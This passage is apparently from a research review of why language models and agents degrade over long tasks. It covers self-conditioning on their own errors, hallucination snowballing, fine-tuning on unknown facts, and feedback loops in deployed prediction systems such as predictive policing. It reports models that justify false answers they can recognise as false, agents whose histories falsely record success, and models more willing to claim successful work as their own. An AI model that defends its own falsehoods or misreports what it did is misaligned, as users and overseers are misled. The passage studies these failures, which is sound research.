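Accuracy could fall for several reasons. The context may have grown long, and models use long texts less reliably than short ones. The context may also contain the model's own errors. Those errors may have changed the environment, for example by leaving a wrong entry in a database, so that the agent faces a different problem. These changes occur together in an ordinary run, so an experimenter has to vary one while holding the others fixed. This is possible at least in principle. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that the number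 of steps is a property of the task, while the amount of text a model can read at once is a property of the model. Software that summarizes old steps can let a model work through a long task with a short context.

### Adding up numbers from a dictionary

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and states the new total. The task has no environment to alter, and the prompt contains the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so any failure is a failure of execution.

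The first experiment tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. By the formula, that corresponds to a constant per-turn accuracy of at most about 95.5%, well below its first-turn accuracy. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones.

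Accuracy on individual turns also fell. Wrong totals carried forward do not fully explain this, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for many turns when they had to do only one of these tasks. They had difficulty doing both while keeping track of a total.

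Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a long context from that of the model's own errors by rewriting the chat history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The context was equally long in every version, so any difference between versions had to come from the errors. With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err when its context contains its own earlier errors.

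In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models that were tracking a changing state in their reasoning made errors on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, would produce this pattern, but so would a run of difficult steps. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an intervention on the earlier errors.

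Scale helped with only one of the two effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still got worse as it filled with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this decline has the same source as a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. After many wrong sums, a predictor assigns a higher probability to another wrong sum because such a record would probably continue that way. If so, self-conditioning is related to self-delusion, since the model treats its own past answers as evidence about what kind of agent is answering, and a better predictor would not be expected to stop doing so.

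Earlier errors did not lower the accuracy of thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out reasoning before each answer. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Two features could explain this, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a text in its existing style. The software also deletes earlier reasoning from the history, and the models did not refer to their old answers in their new reasoning. Accuracy still fell when Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma3 models, which had not been trained this way, to reason step by step and gave them artificial reasoning with errors in it.

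Two remedies that need no training were tested. Telling the model to recheck its previous total before each answer gave mixed results. Gemma3 did better at first but used up its context sooner, while Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes during the check. Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns worked better, and the shorter the window, the longer it kept going. This suits tasks where the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. The improvement is poor evidence for self-conditioning in particular, because a short window removes old errors but also shortens the context.

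In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These scores date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

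The running-sum task is artificial, so they also read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) resembled self-conditioning. For example, an agent kept rewording the same fruitless search. But an agent may also do this because it knows nothing better to try, or because its search really did leave it on the wrong page.

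### Carrying an old error and making a new one

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write a counter, add two numbers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Its answers stayed in the conversation history.

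In 20 runs, the model never got the counter wrong, and its sums were about as accurate late in the task as early on. Errors in recognizing duplicate codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because late steps were harder. Codes could reappear after a gap of 300 steps only later in the task, and the model did not miss a larger share of those that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps than it had before. It also began to report new codes as duplicates, doing so 39 times in 3,740 in the second half, compared with once in 3,860 in the first.

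Self-conditioning doesn't seem necessary for this decline. When Serval counted only steps that followed an error-free history, duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 early steps to 5 in 385 late ones. Five errors are too few to be conclusive, and Serval presents this analysis as exploratory.

In another experiment, Serval changed one line of the model's history so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, these runs contain no further mistakes, because the model correctly added one each time. An error can therefore make every later answer wrong without making the model more error-prone. When a message with the true count preceded every record, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

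The counter also failed without a planted error. Inserting a block of irrelevant text before each record made it fail in all 20 runs, but affected the sums much less, if at all. Placing a correct reminder of the count after that text prevented the failures, with no counter errors in 20 runs of 200 steps, compared with errors in 15 runs without the reminder. Neutral text of the same length did not help. The experimenter, who knew the right answer, supplied the reminder, so a working system would need its own reliable source for the count.

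### Conversations that go wrong early

People rarely put everything they want into their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving word problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Giving the model all the pieces together as a list preserved 95% of the original performance, so rewording the instructions caused little of the drop.

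Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs on an instruction fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and kept relying on it after the user had supplied facts that contradicted it. They wrote that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were longer and tended to contain more assumptions.

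Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did worse when a piecemeal conversation came before the full list of information than when it got the list alone. On four of the tasks, it scored 59.1% in the piecemeal conversations, 76.6% when the user restated all the pieces in a final message, and 90.9% when the same list was the first and only message. Comparing the last two scores doesn't separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of the wrong answers in it.

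*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reports that a method for closing this gap recovers much of the performance. On this view, the first wrong answer is more a misunderstanding than a failure of ability. This explains how a conversation first goes wrong, but the model's own answers may still make the error harder to correct.

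In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its performance by replacing each one with the word "Acknowledged". They replayed 2,973 piecemeal conversations this way, with the same user messages, using five models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, they repeated the word until it was as long as the original reply, and the benefit was practically the same as with the short version (0.068 and 0.069). The improvement therefore came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening them.

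The gain is small compared with the loss that the piecemeal format causes, which averaged about 0.19 across the five models. It is also a net figure, since removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software but lowered them by 0.133 on programming, where earlier code is often worth keeping. Among tasks with a simple pass or fail, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals would probably have happened anyway, because the models' answers varied somewhat between runs.

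Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that a model's earlier replies can both help and hurt its later ones in real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked for code using one method, UMAP, and later for code using another, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code that was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote correct code when its earlier answer was removed. When each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, GPT-5, used as the judge, often rated the responses as good as those based on the full history. Removing the replies altogether reduced quality modestly in the main comparison.

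### Agents that change their environment

Deleting a wrong answer from a chat removes it completely, but deleting a tool call from an agent's history does not undo the call's effects. For example, if the office assistant has merged two suppliers' records, they stay merged after that step is deleted.

Models that use tools can also simply copy their earlier calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models just after a tool call had returned an error message. All six became more likely to write the same call again. The probability of the failed call, measured against a fixed set of four possible actions, rose from near zero before the attempt to a large fraction afterwards. Most of the increase came from having the call's text in the transcript, regardless of the tool's reply.

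Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested newer models, mainly gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5. They froze other agents' runs partway through a task, edited either the history or the environment, and let a model continue. In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up values with tools. In each of 319 frozen runs, the agent had entered a wrong value. Pakhomov and colleagues measured how many of the next few values the model that took over got right. Those values usually included the one the first agent had got wrong.

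A note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Another version edited the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the grid still contained the wrong one. This lowered the share to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history. Hiding the error should have helped if visible errors were the main problem, but the edit also hid the fact that the value still needed fixing, which apparently outweighed any benefit. Part of the difference may be due to the step limit, since most runs used all 24 steps, and more did so after the false history than after the note.

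The second experiment isolates the effect of the environment's state. Each run stopped after an agent had changed a database in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues either kept the change or undid it, and the history showed the change as either a success or a failure. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

| Report in the history | Change present in the database | Change absent |
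|---|---|---|
| Success | 49% | 28% |
| Failure | 38% | 45% |

When the history contained a report of success, the models completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks if the change was missing from the database than if it was present. Models with a true report did almost as well without the change (45%) as with it (49%), so the missing change did little harm by itself. The harm came from the disagreement between the history and the database. In six of the eight models, the effect of the report clearly depended on the state of the database.

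Such disagreements also arise when no experimenter creates them. On the grid task, agents declared 1,074 of their original runs finished, and in 393 of these the grid contained a wrong value that the software had accepted and confirmed. In AppWorld, however, all 72 successful changes that Pakhomov and colleagues checked were in the database, so they had to create the mismatch themselves.

These experiments do not settle whether current reasoning models condition on their own errors when they use tools. The first experiment tested edits to a single error at a time, in a history written by another model, whereas Sinha and colleagues varied the share of errors across a hundred turns. A direct test would vary the share of errors in an agent's own history and restore the same environment each time.

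*When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error also recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This counts against the idea that one mistake usually sets off a cascade, although agents that recover once may be more capable or have easier tasks. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer and applied a stricter standard, under which the same further actions must have the same results after a recovery as if the error had never happened. By that standard, agents seldom tried to restore the earlier state and often could not do it. An agent can therefore get past an error, and even finish its task, without undoing everything the error changed.

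## Experiments on what language models learn about causes from records

In the box game, a model takes its own random choice as proof of where the prize is. Douglas and colleagues describe how the same mistake could occur in text. Someone asks a language model who wrote a research paper. The model is unsure and guesses "Maxwell". Its next input includes the statement that Maxwell is the author, and people who wrote such statements in the training data had usually seen the paper. The model therefore raises the probability of text that fits Maxwell being the author, and elaborates on its guess.

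If the self-delusion account is right, models should defend their own false statements even when they have the knowledge to reject them. They often do, but they may instead be continuing a pattern in the text or imitating people, who tend to stand by what they have just said.

### Defending a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working them out. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17%.

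The models then justified their wrong answers. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor. When asked about their own false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the correct reply was always "no" and a model biased towards "no" would have scored well. Zhang and colleagues call the effect hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

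Plain copying can't explain a factorization that appeared nowhere earlier in the text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a looser version of copying, in which words in the context make associated continuations more likely, as "Lion King" does for "Elton John". "Not prime" could likewise make a factorization more likely. But the other explanations fit as well. People who write that a number isn't prime usually know a factor, so the statement is evidence that one exists. People also seldom give an answer and then argue against it.

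*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests a way to distinguish self-delusion from imitating a mistaken writer. It argues that predicting text requires estimating what the writer believes, and that each word the model samples adds information about that writer. A model could therefore produce what a mistaken person would write next without changing its own estimate of the fact, whereas in self-delusion that estimate changes.

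When asked to reason step by step before answering, the models got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on the prime-number questions and 30% on the flight questions. This suggests that many of the errors occur because a model has to answer before working through the problem. When GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, however, about 95% of those responses contained a claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately.

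*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the estimate. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then made a final choice, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some versions, the second prompt also contained advice from another, fictitious model. Without advice, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden, but when the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average and it never switched. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its mind in 13.1% of cases with the answer visible and 32.5% with it hidden.

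This is what self-delusion predicts, since the model's own earlier answer gave it no new information about the city. But "confidence" here was the probability of the next token after "My final answer is", so a habit of repeating the earlier letter would produce the same numbers. To check for copying, the researchers used an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it was clearly not copying blindly. On a hard question about latitude, though, a visible letter might still influence its answer.

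The model wasn't simply stubborn either. When the fictitious adviser disagreed, its confidence fell at least twice as much as Bayes' rule would justify.

### Whose words they are

Moving a mistake from one speaker to another is a cleaner test of word association. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives an example in which a model's own reply contains the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model ends its turn without correcting it. When the user's message contains the same statement, the model points out the error. Word association can't be the whole explanation, because the wording is the same. Inference could explain the difference if the assistant's statements in the training transcripts were more reliable than the users'. The habit of consistency could also explain it, because writers correct other people more often than they stop to correct themselves.

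*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that recent models don't reliably object to a false statement in a user's request for information, even if they can identify it as false when asked to verify it. The gap that Zhang and colleagues found therefore extends beyond a model's own words. Models also objected less when the statement was attributed to a textbook than to a friend. A reader who treats statements as evidence would do the same, although people also defer to textbooks out of politeness or habit.

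Models can learn to correct themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters, and all of them recovered at least sometimes. Excluding DeepSeek-R1, success fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points. The drop was 78.1 points for models under 30 billion parameters and 41.7 for larger ones. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was the only model without a substantial drop. This fits Douglas and colleagues' claim that training on a model's own output removes self-delusion, but a single model is weak evidence. The smaller drop in larger models also seems to conflict with their claim that scale doesn't help.

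Their argument depends on a model being unable to distinguish its own actions from recorded ones. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models trained as assistants can do so, at least implicitly. They measured the entropy of five such models' next-token predictions as each model read its own and the others' answers to the same 20 prompts. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible tokens. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference before its assistant training. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's role. Preference training extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Models of about 2 billion parameters hardly showed it.

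To avoid self-delusion, a model would also have to give its own statements less weight as evidence. Lower entropy shows only that the model is more certain how its text will continue. It does not show that the model is more certain of the facts, or that it gives its own statements less weight.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models notice when an experimenter inserts text into their side of a conversation. When asked, some frontier models could identify the inserted text. Some also drifted back to their usual opinion without identifying the text, and this tendency was only weakly related to the ability to identify it. When models were only told to continue, they almost never objected. Their judgments about whether they had written the text also depended on surface features such as style, and some models were more likely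 to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. A model that disowns failed work may therefore be reacting to the failure rather than to who wrote it.

### Answers without grounds

Training on other people's answers may also explain why a model guesses so readily. An annotator who answers "Hubbard County" to the question "Where is Benedict located?" knows the answer or has looked it up. That knowledge is a hidden cause, like the clerk's phone call, because the training example contains only the question and the answer. A model that doesn't know the fact may therefore learn to respond to such questions with a confident place name.

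Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked the model each question 170 times, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

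The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. While it had learned only a few, they did little harm, but accuracy fell as it learned more. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where accuracy is in percent, and k and u are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Learning unknown facts equal to 10% of the dataset therefore cost about 0.8 percentage points.

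Accuracy fell most when the dataset contained only unknown facts. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% if training stopped at the best point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general behavior of giving answers it has no basis for.

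Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% as training continued. With the original answers, it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. But by the end, the model trained with "I don't know" answered only 55.6% of the questions, so it got about 34% of all questions right and 21% wrong, compared with 39% and 61% for the model trained on the original answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

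*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's false answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. This supports the idea that models learn how to respond when they don't know the answer. Changing the fine-tuning answers to unfamiliar questions changes that response.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives evidence for a different mechanism, interference between similar facts. When a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city with a natural-sounding name, was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the locations of places with names like "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, even with many new facts. The model had no grounds for either kind of answer, so if it had learned a general habit of making things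 up, both should have caused mistakes. Related work summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

Both mechanisms may be real, because the experiments measured different errors. Interference better explains why a model loses facts it could previously recall, while imitation explains how it responds to questions it could never answer. Penalizing changes in the model's existing predictions during training, or freezing some of its parameters, protects old facts, but neither method trains the model to respond "I don't know" when asked about facts it hasn't learned.

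### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the best evidence that imitation can teach more than correlations. The paper proposes that a model can learn from records how to experiment to discover what causes what, and then use the result. If it does this when deployed, it gets the causal information it needs from its own experiments.

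One experiment tested this with a small transformer and simulated systems of five variables, A to E. Every episode had a new set of causal links. An expert set each variable in turn and watched how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to set. The transformer learned by behavior cloning from records of these episodes. D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was on the strongest causal path to E.

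The cloned policy still got close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a version with ten variables, the policy learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations that were never marked together in training.

This is consistent with the theory of self-delusion, because the expert in the box game knows where the prize is without looking, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' expert starts out ignorant and the record contains everything it finds out. The order of its experiments also doesn't depend on the causal links, so a model that treats its own experiments as the expert's draws no false conclusion from them. The method needs records of someone's experiments and their results.

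Explanations can supply some of the information missing from the actions. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Models that also learned to predict explanations mentioning one of these features later chose by that feature when the three indicated different objects.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. Its prompt contained four worked examples of experimenting to find which of three features was relevant, and only two of the features were ever relevant in these examples. Chinchilla could apply the strategy when the third feature was relevant, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. It picked from a list of options, and the researchers had selected the examples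 for good performance on the two familiar features. The result therefore shows that a model can use the strategy under favorable conditions, but not that it would start experimenting without being prompted. The researchers expect models with interactive training to develop more robust strategies.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

A model can describe a good experiment and still not carry it out. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this gap in Google's Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). The task was a slot machine with several buttons, each with an unknown average payoff. Over 50 rounds with ten buttons, even the largest model tried only 6.5 buttons on average. It settled early on the button that had paid best so far.

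To test whether the 27-billion-parameter model lacked the knowledge, the researchers told it to write out a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), calculate each button's score, and act on the result. UCB adds a bonus to a button's average payoff, and the bonus is larger for buttons with fewer tries. The calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases. Even then, the model pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried (58%, or 64% according to the paper's introduction) more often than the button with the highest score overall (21%).

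This is the opposite of what snowballing would suggest, since a snowballing model gives too much weight to its own wrong statements. Here the model gives too little weight to a correct one, so a general tendency to treat its own text as evidence can't explain both results. A predictor's calculation and its choice of button are separate predictions, and next-token training doesn't guarantee that the choice will follow from the calculation unless the training text shows people acting on such calculations.

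When one button appeared many times in the smallest model's history, the model chose that button in 96% of cases, whatever the payoff. The largest model did so in 14% of cases, so this bias shrank with scale, while the reluctance to explore remained. Schmied and colleagues compare the bias to the copycat policies in robotics.

The researchers then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and choices, and both got better results. The smaller model had tried 40% of the buttons before training. Afterward it tried about half, or 70% when it received a bonus for each new button. After short histories, it chose the most frequent button in 35% of cases instead of 70%, but after long ones it still chose that button too often. The researchers measured the gap between calculation and choice on the largest model, so these results are only indirect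 evidence that reinforcement learning closes it.

Models fine-tuned to imitate UCB, using 32,000 of its games, also did about as well as UCB. The algorithm has no hidden knowledge and its games show it exploring, as Lampinen and colleagues' argument requires. This suggests that supervised learning can teach exploration, and that the original models explored poorly because their training text contained too few examples of it. All of these models are small by current standards.

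### Does text contain enough about causes?

According to the scaling hypothesis, simple predictive training is a sufficient basis for generally capable AI if developers use enough data, computing power and parameters. Some AI safety researchers object that such training can leave a model confused about causes at any scale.

Suppose that people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't, and that the records omit the weather. If 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, the right prediction for someone in shorts is 77%. In a place where only 20% of those days are sunny, it is 38%. Adding data from more places only changes the average, unless something in the records reveals the place or the weather. However accurate the prediction becomes, it can't be used to work out whether handing out shorts would sell more ice cream.

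Defenders of scaling reply that text, unlike a table with a missing column, may contain other details from which a large model can work out the weather. They add that the model is also trained on physics textbooks, medical trials and accounts of people fixing software, and that humans learn most of their science from reading too. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the results of an experiment are still causal evidence when a model gets them from text instead of running the experiment.

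The critics reply that a model may be able to list possible hidden causes without knowing which one is at work, and may recite a causal fact without using it when it acts. Schmied and colleagues' results show that the second worry is realistic, at least for small models. The two sides also disagree about whether further training would remove the confusion or only teach the model new correlations that hold in the training environment and fail elsewhere.

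The success of today's agents doesn't establish what language models learn about causes from records alone, because developers also train these agents on the results of the agents' own actions. A better test would be to train models of increasing size on next-token prediction alone, using invented systems that no existing text describes. One set of models would be trained only on observations, another on observations and statements about causes, and a third on records of experiments. Each model would then predict what follows an action randomly picked for it, and choose actions of its own.

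If the errors of the second or third set shrank towards zero with size, and their choices improved to match, text of that kind would be enough. If the errors leveled off and fell further only after the models trained on the results of their own actions, the critics would be right about prediction alone. Applying the answer to real models would also require estimating how much internet text records experiments with their results, and how much reports only the conclusions.

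## Observations of systems in use

A predictor that takes no actions can still change its later data, because people act on its predictions. Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

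### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people make decisions with that model. Ordinary supervised learning assumes one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead evaluate a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining it on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

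Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, using mathematics that also fits the bank. Suppose one kind of applicant defaults with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the model predicts 0.5 + θ, and a second, safer kind defaults with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ when the model predicts 0.5 − θ. A bank that has so far treated everyone alike (θ = 0) sees 70% of the first kind default. It trains a model that predicts 70%, acts on it, and sees 74% default. Retraining raises the prediction to 74% and the default rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, both soon converge to 75%, where the model is stable and its predictions are exactly right.

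The optimal model predicts an 83.3% chance of default for these applicants, and 76.7% of them default. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because overstating the risk pushes more of them into default and so makes the outcome less uncertain. "Optimal" therefore means only that the model minimizes the loss. Unless the loss measures what the bank or its customers want, neither model necessarily gives them the best outcome.

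Developers often retrain a model when its predictions drift. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold, so a tiny change in the model can change the data abruptly. It includes an example where an optimal model exists but no stable one does. Even when a stable model exists, it can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, as some examples in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) show. In one of them, methods that look for stable models maximize performative risk instead of minimizing it.

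### Patrols that create their own records

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records list 11 offenses in the first and 10 in the second. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded offenses, and only crimes that the patrol discovers enter the records. The patrol goes to the first district every day, because only that district's count can rise. If it discovers an offense every second day, the counts after 100 days are 61 and 10. A model trained on these records predicts that all new entries will come from the first district. This prediction is always correct, and retraining doesn't change it, but it misrepresents where crime happens.

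Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed a less rigid rule, under which the patrol picks a district at random in proportion to the records. If crime is equal, the first district's share of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. Starting from 11 and 10 recorded crimes, the final share averages 52% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a lasting split of 65 to 35 would not be unusual. If crime differs even slightly, patrols eventually concentrate in the district with more crime. When a visit has an 11% chance of finding a crime in the first district and a 10% chance in the other, the first district's share approaches 100%, whereas dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

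The remedy is to discard some of the discovered offenses before retraining. If the patrol goes to one of two districts 90% of the time, the police drop 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in the other. The remaining discoveries reflect the crime rates instead of the patrol schedule. Discarding the others has the same purpose as leaving out the factors for a model's own actions in the theory of self-delusion. Reports from residents don't depend on where the patrol goes, but Ensign and colleagues show that adding them weakens the feedback loop without removing it.

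Ensign and colleagues also tested the loop in simulations that started from real police records in Oakland, using estimates of drug use to stand in for true crime. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379), those estimates implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the first. The simple model ended up sending all of them there. With the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the split varied widely across 300 simulated years. After the correction, it fluctuated around the right value. Because the patrols and their discoveries were simulated, these results show that the algorithm can produce a loop, but not that it did so in Oakland. They also assume that officers and residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail where this is false.

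### Patients whose treatment the model ignores

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether models could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. In the hospital records, these patients did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was effective. A hospital that used this prediction to send them home would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

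Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of model that graphs each input's contribution. It learned the same rule about asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, and they suspect the reason is the same. The problem did not show up in the model's accuracy. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five models they compared. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

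The pattern is real, but it caused no harm because the researchers noticed the rule in time in the 1990s. They also rejected their most accurate models, neural networks, because nobody could tell what similar rules the networks had learned.

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* objects that the original model made no mistake, because it correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care. Its developers wanted to know who would survive at home, and they had stated their assumption that the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients. That assumption was wrong for asthma patients. On this reading, the error was in how the prediction was used, and Douglas and colleagues say the same about models that act.

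Asthma is probably not the only case. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* found that, in pneumonia records from 1989, the risk of death jumps at certain values of blood urea nitrogen, a substance that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Untreated risk should rise smoothly, so the jumps suggest that doctors start or change treatment at those values. A model trained on such records learns the combined effect of the illness and the doctors' habits.

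*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows why a hospital might not notice that a model is doing harm in use. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to limit the treatment to patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation.

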